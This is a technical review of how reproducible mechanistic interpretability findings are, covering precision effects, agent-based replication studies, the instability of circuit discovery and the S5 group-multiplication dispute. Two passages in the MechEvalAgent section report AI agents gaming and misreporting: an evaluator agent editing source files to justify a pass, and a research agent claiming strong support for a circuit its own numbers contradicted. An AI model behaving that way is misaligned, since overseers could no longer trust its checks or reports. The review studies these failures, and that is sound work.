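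In the invented IOI patch from earlier, the logits lay between 12 and 15, where bf16 values are 0.0625 apart, so storing them in bf16 changes each by at most about 0.03. The score combines four logits, so this rounding could change it by at most 0.125, compared with its value of 1.5. Rounding in earlier layers adds more error, but probably not enough to matter for an effect as large as 1.5.

Some models are much more sensitive to numerical precision. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the loss of Pythia-70M, a small language model, rises from 4.55 to 6.68 in bf16. The model's logits share a large offset, with a median of 1,061, while the top two typically differ by only 0.73. A shared offset doesn't affect the softmax, but bf16 values of that size are 8 apart, so rounding can erase the differences between logits. Adding 1,050 to every logit in the invented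 IOI example wouldn't change the model's probabilities in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 all four logits in the patching score would round to 1,064 and the score would fall from 1.5 to 0. Stating the precision is therefore essential when a paper reports a patching result for such a model.

Rounding errors can also obscure small effects, such as the interaction between two patches. Researchers measure this interaction by subtracting the patches' separate effects from their combined effect. The calculation uses four outputs that may be nearly equal, so the rounding errors can be as large as the result. *Finite Interaction Lens* (Fujisawa, 2026) tested this in a model that handles images and text by lowering the precision of part of one MLP layer. Even the least precise method gave the same strongest interaction as the fp32 reference in all 80 comparisons, although in five of them the gap between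 the two strongest interactions was too small to guarantee this. The ranking was much more stable than the individual numbers, at least for this layer of this model.

Automated circuit discovery, which patches a network's connections one by one to decide which belong in a circuit, can fail at very low numerical precision. *PAHQ* (2025) found that directly cutting the precision from 32 to 8 bits made the method ineffective because small internal values became zero.

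*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends measuring the noise before interpreting a score, by replaying the run with no intervention, and reporting no effect smaller than the variation between replays. But replays that use the same kernels may all contain the same rounding error, so Fujisawa points out that agreement between them is not evidence of accuracy. He adds that effects near the limit of the number format's precision need a comparison at higher precision.

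Experiments on text that the model generates are harder to reproduce. In Khatri's bf16 runs, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token, the output had changed for a quarter of inputs. No token changed in fp32. He also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as sentiment from the model's internal values. Between runs, 12.9% of the probes' predictions changed where the generated tokens differed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the tokens matched. Saving the generated text and using it for every later analysis would remove most of this variation.

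### What happens when someone tries to run the code

More ordinary problems often stop a second researcher before rounding matters. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a mechanistic interpretability project, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. They applied it to 30 research outputs, 20 of them produced by an AI research agent.

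| Type of output | Number | Checklist items passed | Average time for a human evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent replications of published work, including the IOI circuit | 10 | 75.0% | 1.0 hour |
| Agent projects on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm | 10 | 75.7% | 2.3 hours |
| Code repositories by human researchers | 10 | 78.9% | 3.35 hours |

MechEvalAgent uses pass/fail checklists. The coherence items include whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the project reports uncertainty. The reproducibility items cover whether each block of code runs and computes what its description says it should, whether the software environment can be restored, and whether new results are within 5% of the originals. For generalisability, the system looks for at least one example of the finding in a new model or new data. To test reproducibility, an agent in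 a fresh session gets the plan and the code but not the report, so it cannot copy the reported numbers. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.

Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. The first figure counts projects with any defect, whether a broken environment or just a repeated block of code, so it is not the share of findings that failed to reproduce. Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and recorded a failure if an item failed in any of the three runs, and one failed item was enough to put a project in the 90%. Pass rates rose when they counted only failures that appeared in at least two of the three runs. The reproducibility checklist also penalises code that duplicates another block or doesn't contribute to the project's goal, though neither fault changes a result. Human evaluators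 agreed with MechEvalAgent on the duplication item only 30% to 40% of the time.

The 90% figure covers human and agent outputs together, but it implies a minimum for the human repositories. If more than 90% of the 30 outputs failed at least one item, at most two passed everything, so at least eight of the ten human repositories had a failure. Some of these failures were serious. One repository, for a method of erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two of the paper's evaluations, the probe analysis and the tests of resistance to attack. Another, for a study of how models track characters' beliefs, contained a notebook that wouldn't open because its file was missing closing brackets. The human repositories did better on statistics, with six of the ten passing the item on reporting uncertainty, compared with none of the 20 agent outputs.

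To check MechEvalAgent, three human experts filled in the same checklists. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported another 51 that the experts had missed. Agreement with the experts was above 80% for the full system, but fell to about 45% on average when the researchers removed its access to the code or its ability to run it. The experts also rated the system's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5. But all three experts were also authors of the paper, and only one of them examined each output, so the study could not measure how often two experts would agree. In early runs, the system sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, which the team then largely prevented with stricter instructions.

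One of the 51 extra failures shows how a small omission can produce a different number. The research agent was replicating published work on how a model predicts three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" from "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. MechEvalAgent found an overlapping circuit but got 0.72 in all three runs. The tolerance was 5%, so only a result between about 0.63 and 0.69 would have passed.

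The cause was one expression in the code that limited the calculation to the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. Rerunning the original code unchanged would presumably have given 0.66 again, even though following the instructions gave a different result. The omission matters despite the higher score, because a reader cannot tell whether the first 20 examples were used for convenience or chosen for the result they gave.

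It is also unclear whether 0.66 and 0.72 really disagree. If logit correlation is an ordinary correlation across examples, a value of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85, and the replication's 0.72 is well inside it. If the original report had given that interval, the change would have looked like sampling variation, and readers would have known how little 20 examples could establish.

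### Testing a claim without the paper

Giving a second team only the claim and letting them design their own experiment is a more demanding test than rerunning the code. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tried this with AI agents. They gave their system, also called Mechanist, the target claim from each of 16 recent papers, without access to the paper or its code. The papers covered nine topics, including safety, reasoning and multilingual models. They ran the same test on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research.

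Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, scored the attempts with the same criteria. The human scores for Mechanist were:

| Aspect | Score | Examples of what the judges looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Data usage | 87.2% | Enough data, with no overlap between training and test sets |
| Experimental design | 83.3% | Real interventions for causal claims, and suitable controls |
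| Execution | 92.2% | No unannounced switch to a smaller dataset or fewer models |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% | Sound statistics, and results that trace back to actual runs |

These scores were about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist's. The language models also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins. Performance varied by topic, and Mechanist's human score on safety claims was only 67.4%. Some of the differences between systems had clear causes. AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing software and wrong file paths. Claude Code sometimes replaced the method a claim required. One experiment required Recursive Feature Machines, a technique for finding directions in a model's internal values, but Claude Code used a different technique for steering the model.

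The percentages measure how well the systems carried out the research, not how many of the 16 claims held up. The criteria allow a result that contradicts the paper to score well if the system explains the discrepancy plausibly, so a score of 86.5% for analysis could accompany a confirmation or a refutation. Wang, Fang and colleagues designed both the system and the comparison, so an outside group would need to repeat the trial before anyone relied on the exact margins.

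### When the agent already knows the answer

A language model may have been trained on a paper, or a summary of it, and may recall the findings even when the paper is withheld. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of published circuits from six tasks and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent proposed hypotheses and designed its own experiments, using about 14 tool calls per component. Another language model, GPT-5, compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones, and the match was fairly close but imperfect.

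The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. It named the three Name Mover heads and the four S-Inhibition heads by layer and number and explained their roles, but it listed five Duplicate Token heads, while the original circuit has three. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it never said it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. On a task about tracking which box holds which object, Claude showed no sign of recalling the paper but could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

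Haklay and colleagues tested whether the experiments contributed to the agent's performance on the IOI task by corrupting the results it received. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version and increased the shuffled share in steps. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. Memory alone cannot explain the performance, because accuracy should then have stayed about the same throughout. Below 70%, either the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise, or memory filled in what the results no longer showed. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

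The published answers are not always a reliable standard either. Earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that remembered the label would have scored higher than one that followed the evidence. Results also varied substantially between runs of the same agent, so a single run may agree with a paper partly by luck.

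Memorization poses a somewhat different risk in the Mechanist trial. Mechanist received each claim at the start, so it did not need to recall the conclusion, but its underlying model could still have memorized which layers or heads to examine. It also uses a knowledge graph of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, some of which may be closely related to the 16 papers. Choosing recent papers reduces the risk only if the underlying model finished training before they appeared, and even then a well-informed guess may be enough to match the original result. Agreement with the original paper is therefore weak evidence of independent replication. The new measurements are stronger evidence if they come from runs that others can inspect and that could have contradicted the claim.

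A replication's measurements need checking as well as its conclusion. In the MechEvalAgent study, a research agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, so a reader who compared only the conclusions would have counted the replication as successful. But in the agent's own test, the circuit retained −4.2% of the baseline logit difference, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published finding.

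## How much does the result depend on the analyst's settings?

Rerunning an experiment's code repeats the choices of the person who wrote it, but another competent analyst studying the same question in the same model would make some of those choices differently. Researchers have tested the effect of these choices mostly on circuits, because software can now search for them automatically and repeat the search thousands of times under different settings.

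### How software finds a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand. Automated methods treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each component to every later component that can read its output from the residual stream. A head usually has separate edges for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 156 components and 32,491 edges, and the software has to select the edges that belong to the circuit.

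The best-known algorithm is ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, as activation patching does, and works backwards from the output:

1. Take one edge and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted run.
2. Measure how far the model's output has moved from the original, usually with KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
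3. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, discard the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Move to the next edge, with all the discarded edges still corrupted.

ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests edges. If either of two edges can carry a signal, ACDC discards the one it tests first and then keeps the other.

ACDC runs the network once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with an estimate. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

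$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the derivative gives the change in the metric $L$ for a small change in what $v$ receives. The score is therefore the size of the patch multiplied by the slope of the metric. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) states that EAP scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. The analyst then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

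EAP's score for an edge can be wrong because it uses the slope at a single point. Suppose an edge carries 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric rises by 1 per unit until the edge's value reaches 2, then stays flat. Patching in the corrupted value would lower the metric by 2, but the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean values. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 4 between the clean and corrupted values gives the correct effect of 2.

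All three methods leave decisions to the analyst, including the corrupted prompts, the metric and the cut-off for keeping an edge. The cut-off alone has a large effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose ACDC's cut-off from a list of 11 values. Moving it to the next value up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three.

### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

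The analyst also has to choose how to judge the finished circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reviewed how researchers measured faithfulness by ablation and found that the scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the method. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

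Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) show the effect in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* with CircuitKIT, a software library that runs several discovery algorithms in the same framework. They searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and scored each circuit twice, once with the rest of the network set to its values from the corrupted prompt and once with the rest set to zero. On both scales, 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

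| Algorithm | Rest of network corrupted | Rest of network set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP, which takes a different path between the two prompts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T, which splits each value into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 |

CD-T ranks last of these four on one score and first on the other. For Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, EAP-IG's circuit scored 1.00 and 0.24. Readers would not see these large gaps if a paper reported only one score.

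Even the ranking of ACDC against EAP-IG depends on the set-up. In the same comparison, ACDC scored only 0.21 and 0.04, which Seth and colleagues attribute to forcing its result into a fixed number of components. Makou and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared circuits by their edges on a copying task. In their larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%.

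Researchers also differ on whether to test a circuit with only the edges the algorithm selected or with every outgoing edge of the circuit's components. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge could raise a circuit's measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so much of the apparent success can come from edges that are not in the circuit.

Faithfulness scores for single prompts need particular care because the score is a ratio, with the difference between the clean and corrupted runs as its denominator. If the two runs are 4 apart on the metric and the circuit misses the full model's value by 0.2, faithfulness is off by 5%. If they are only 0.1 apart, the same miss puts it off by 200%. Wu and colleagues found one prompt where the error was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit. They traced the worst scores mainly to prompts on which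 the full model barely distinguished the two answers. A few very bad scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the circuit is missing something important.

### Fifteen thousand ways to run one study

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders focused on how researchers score a circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices together and asked whether analysts who chose differently would tell a regulator different things.

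The legal setting is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assesses the measures needed to interpret the system's outputs. People affected by certain automated decisions also have a right to an explanation of the system's role. None of the passages Mahale quotes requires a circuit. He assumes that a provider might offer one as evidence, and that this evidence is worth little if a second analyst with the same model and software would file an incompatible circuit.

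He used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, took every setting from a published implementation, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The grid had seven discovery objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Two ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so ablation and corruption together give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. One objective crashed every time because of an error in the library, which left 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications (complete sets of choices).

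A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The main version of the statement gives the part of the network where the circuit is concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in its output would have mixed with variation in the circuits.

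His main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random yield different statements. If $N$ specifications yield a statement and $n_c$ of them yield statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Suppose three of six hypothetical specifications point to early layers, two to late layers and one to middle layers. The sum is 3×2 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 8 and the denominator is 6×5 = 30, so $F$ = 1 − 8/30, or 73.3%. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because 11 of the 15 possible pairs disagree, while three agree on "early" and one agrees on "late". The highest possible value of $F$ rises with the number of statements, from about 50% for two equally common statements to about 89% for nine.

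In Mahale's study, 7,561 specifications yielded a statement, and the flip rate was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%). He had decided in advance to call the statements unstable if the rate exceeded 20%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the total, and the next, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. These two contradict each other about where GPT-2 small does this task. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if it covers at least 80% of the defensible specifications, or 90% or 95% under a stricter standard, and the most common statement falls far short of 80%.

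A regulator might try to solve the problem by prescribing one setting. The table shows the flip rate that would remain if every analyst made the same choice for that setting and differed on the rest.

| Choice made the same for everyone | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
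| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |

The metric matters most for the statement but accounts for only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounts for 78.8%. A regulator who looked only at variation in circuit size would therefore mistakenly standardise the ablation method and corrupted prompts instead of the metric.

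### How much of the disagreement comes from size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, because the threshold rule lets the size vary. The 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges each contain nearly a third of the network's edges, and all of them yielded the same statement. Judging by the counts, it was "early layers, distributed", the most common statement overall, and these circuits make up two-thirds of those that yielded it. Much of the conflict between "early" and "late" is therefore between very large circuits and small ones.

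Mahale controlled for this in two steps. He first dropped the size class from the statement, leaving only the layers, which lowered the flip rate to 57.3%. He then also restricted the comparison to circuits with the same number of edges, which lowered it to 27.1% (interval 25.5% to 28.6%). That is much lower than the headline rate but still above his limit of 20%.

The 27.1% figure averages very different cases. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, every circuit yielded the same statement, but so did every random circuit, because a circuit that large touches almost every component. Agreement at those sizes is therefore uninformative. Without them, Mahale's figures imply that two circuits of the same size yield different statements about 45% of the time.

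Size also affects how closely the circuits themselves appear to match. Jaccard overlap divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%. Across Mahale's pairs of circuits, the median overlap was 4% and the mean was 14%. But a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1%, even though the two are compatible. By his counts, the circuits differ in size in about 79% of the pairs. The 4% median therefore makes the circuits seem to conflict more than they do, but the size of this effect can't be determined from the pooled figure.

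With circuit size held fixed, discovered circuits flip less often than random ones, 27.5% of the time compared with 42.3%. Pooling all sizes also reverses this comparison. The flip rate is then 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random circuits of matching sizes, which would suggest that discovery is worse than picking edges at random. Mahale explicitly rejects the conclusion that discovered circuits are no better than random ones. They carry information about the model, but they still disagree too often to meet his standard for filing.

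More than half of the specifications (8,279) produced no statement because no circuit met the threshold. This happened to 0.3% of specifications that used comprehensiveness as the metric, compared with 63% to 78% for the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness scores a circuit by the damage done when it is removed. It therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining results instead of the planned 25%. Mahale disclosed this pattern before the main run and did not adjust for it, so the headline rate partly reflects which settings produced a statement.

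Mahale's figures also weight every combination of settings equally. Real analysts probably cluster around a few familiar combinations, so 73.2% is not the probability that two real teams would disagree. He treats the grid as a design rather than a sample of analysts, and limits his confidence intervals accordingly. The study covers one small model and one task. He had planned a second run on Pythia-160M but had not carried it out when he published the study in August 2026. The study is good evidence that defensible settings can change the conclusion, but much weaker evidence of how often they would in a large current model.

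### Changes that should not matter

Mahale's analysts differ on important choices, such as which metric to use. Circuits can also change when the analyst alters something irrelevant to the question.

The heads in a layer are numbered arbitrarily, but the circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests them. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on IOI several times with the same threshold, changing only the order of heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits were larger and agreed even less, with 302 of 6,951 edges appearing in all of them.

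EAP doesn't depend on the order of the heads, but Chen and colleagues found that it depends on the names in the prompts. EAP selected different edges when they replaced John and Mary with Alice and Bob, even though the IOI task stayed the same. The two sets of edges overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges.

Chen and colleagues also searched for disagreement directly. After finding one circuit, they trained a second search with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit had to work with all other edges set to zero, a stricter condition than usual. The search found two IOI circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both 100% accurate, that shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. That is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random circuits of those sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every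 circuit.

The search settings also affected these results. With another method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between two IOI runs was 34% when the circuit had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. It fell to 6.4% when the circuit only had to get the task right, which more circuits can do.

Some of those solutions may also differ from what the intact model does. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head may lower the score of every name in the sentence each time it appears. The repeated name's score would then drop twice, leaving the correct name with the higher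 score. If so, the circuit gets the right answers by a method that depends on the ablation, and its accuracy is weak evidence about how the full network solves the task.

### New samples and new wording

EAP-IG selects edges by averaging their scores over a set of prompts, so the circuit it finds is an estimate from a sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) analysed it this way in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and found that the circuits changed substantially when they drew new prompts from the same distribution or when they paraphrased the prompts. Wu and colleagues tried to explain both effects and reached a different conclusion about each.

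Part of the variation between samples comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ equal steps and records an internal value $a^k$ and a slope $g^k$ at each step. It then weights all the slopes equally, as if the internal value also moved in equal steps. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP (conductance-based EAP), which weights each slope by the distance the value actually moved:

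$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose the value goes from 0 to 3 and then to 4, with slopes of 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives 4/2 × (1 + 0) = 2, while CEAP gives 1×3 + 0×1 = 3. Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches add up to the output, CEAP always ranks them by the effect of patching each one, while EAP-IG may not. They also drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits each method found. Across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did. Better scoring can therefore reduce this instability.

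The effect of wording looks harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test subject-verb agreement, where the model has to follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The researchers saw the same dependence on templates for IOI and another standard task. If an analyst averages scores over several templates, the resulting circuit may be a mixture that matches none of them, and it will depend on how many prompts of each kind the analyst included.

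Wu and colleagues infer that the model uses redundant algorithms for what people regard as one task. They also infer that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can list all the templates. They report one case where a circuit taken from one prompt had the opposite of its intended effect on another, pushing the model towards singular verbs instead of plural ones. But most of their evidence is low overlap between sets of edges, and different sets of edges can do the same thing.

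### Different circuits, same computation?

Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuit found for a task depends on how common the prompt's words are in the training data. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some distracting words, then "A B C", and has to produce "D". This let them vary word frequency without changing the task. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using four bands of word frequency and a mixed control. They ran each combination three times, which gave 75 circuits.

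The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger, but Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference "phantom specialization". Edges found only with rare words also helped with common words, and the reverse. In the four larger models, a core of edges that most bands shared was enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when the researchers swapped internal values between runs with rare and common words. Their explanation is that the network has spare routes for the same signal, and ACDC keeps one or another depending on small details of the data.

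A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference in all six. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern as the copying task. The tests could still miss advantages of about one to three percentage points of accuracy, and they did not examine single token positions or features inside a component.

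This is a serious objection to Mahale's argument. If his circuits are interchangeable routes through one mechanism, a high flip rate shows only which route the software picked. He anticipated the objection and checked whether his circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts. But two circuits that each get 70% of prompts right, with unrelated errors, will agree on 58% by chance (49% where both are right and 9% where both are wrong). Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and he concludes that they are not functionally interchangeable.

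That conclusion goes further than his evidence. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits, about what guessing between the two names would give, to 95% for the largest. A third of his circuits had only 10 edges. Circuits that can't do the task will naturally have unrelated failures, so those failures don't show whether circuits that can do it share a mechanism. One likely reason such circuits were included is that comprehensiveness, the metric behind most of the surviving results, doesn't require a circuit to do the task alone. The largest circuits agreed on 92% of prompts, and the low kappa means their few errors fell on different prompts. Two versions of the same mechanism could behave that way if their errors came from borderline cases. Mahale's test compares only answers, whereas Makou and colleagues also moved edges and internal values from one condition to another.

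Neither study answers the question for the other's circuits. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the algorithm, metric, ablation and threshold rule fixed, so their result does not show that circuits found with different metrics are equivalent. Applying their transfer tests to the Mahale circuits that perform the task well would address the disagreement.

Even complete equivalence between circuits would not fix the statements in Mahale's study. If a network can perform a task through several routes, a filing that locates the task in the early layers is wrong or incomplete when another valid circuit locates it in the late layers. A claim about what the network computes could still hold if the analyst states it in terms that do not depend on the route.

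### Where circuits are stable

Circuits can look very stable when most settings are fixed. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on two tasks in six models from different families and repeated each search with three samples of prompts. The circuits from different samples had an average overlap of 0.80 to 0.92, which seems impossible to reconcile with Mahale's median of 0.04.

Most of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers varied and what they counted.

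| Study | What changed | What the overlap counts | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues | Sample of prompts | Heads and MLP layers | 0.80–0.92 |
| Chen and colleagues, two searches | Penalty for reusing edges | Edges | 0.04 |
| Mahale | Seven settings together | Edges | 0.04 (median) |

Seth and colleagues counted whole components, and their circuits kept 70% of them. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54. Edges are a finer unit, since two circuits can contain the same heads and connect them differently. The circuits were still more stable than chance would explain, because an overlap of 0.80 means that the discarded components overlap by about 0.59, compared with 0.18 by chance.

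Mahale's own figures are consistent with this, because prescribing the random seed, which selects the prompts, lowered his flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The sample of prompts matters little compared with the choice of metric or algorithm. CircuitKIT's results also show the effect of the algorithm. On IOI, the top 15 components that EAP and its variants selected included 9 or 10 of the 15 heads that Seth and colleagues took from the original account. CD-T's top 15 included none of those heads, although its circuit scored well on both faithfulness tests. Twelve of its 15 components were MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had left in place throughout, so part of this disagreement comes from a choice in the original study.

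A method can also produce stability by leaving doubtful components undecided. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) present a method that works with any discovery algorithm. They run the algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and count how often it selects each component or edge. With a threshold of 95%, they keep an edge if more than 95% of the runs select it, exclude it if more than 95% leave it out, and otherwise leave it undecided. The final circuit contains only the edges they keep.

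They also calculate how many examples somebody could add, delete or replace without changing the outcome of the vote on a certified edge. If each subset omits an example with probability $p$ and the vote threshold is $\tau$, that number is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

with the result rounded down. For $p$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95, the settings they used for image models, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Omitting 99% of the examples from each subset raises $r$ to 59, but then the original dataset has to be large enough for 1% of it to support a search. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

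Abstaining did not make the circuits less accurate. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On prompts from a different distribution, both were nearly perfectly accurate, but the certified circuit used 48.7% of the edges and EAP-IG used 80%. This suggests that many of the edges that appear with some samples but not others are unnecessary, which fits the spare routes that Makou and colleagues describe.

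The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. An analyst who switches the metric from logit difference to KL divergence, or replaces EAP-IG with ACDC, is certifying the output of a different procedure. Two analysts could therefore obtain certified circuits with different edges for the same task.

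## Can a repeatable experiment support a wrong explanation?

An experiment can give the same result with new code, new data and new settings even when the explanation for that result is false, or is one of many that fit equally well. The best-documented case comes from small networks that learned to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied nearly identical networks, agreed on much of what they measured, and published three different accounts of the algorithm. These are toy networks and the dispute is over, but few other disputes in the field have reached such a clear outcome.

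### The group-multiplication dispute

The teams worked mostly with the group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five items in a row. The product *ab* means rearranging by *b* and then by *a*, and the result is also one of the 120. The network receives *a* and *b* and must output *ab*. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so a researcher can check all of them, which nobody can do for a language model.

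The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its logit for a candidate answer $c$ is

$$f(c \mid a,b) = w(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(a) + r_i(b)\big]$$

Each neuron looks up one number for $a$ and one for $b$ and adds them. The ReLU function turns a negative sum into zero. A positive sum raises or lowers the logit of each answer according to the neuron's output weights $u_i$.

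Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. With four items, one can picture the items as corners of a tetrahedron. Each rearrangement is then a rotation or reflection, which a 3×3 matrix describes. The "standard" representation of S5 does the same for five points in four dimensions. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

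1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$.

In the standard representation, the trace is the number of items left in place, minus 1. If $c$ is correct, $abc^{-1}$ leaves every item in place, so $c$ gets the highest possible score, 4. An answer that differs from the correct one by one swap scores 2.

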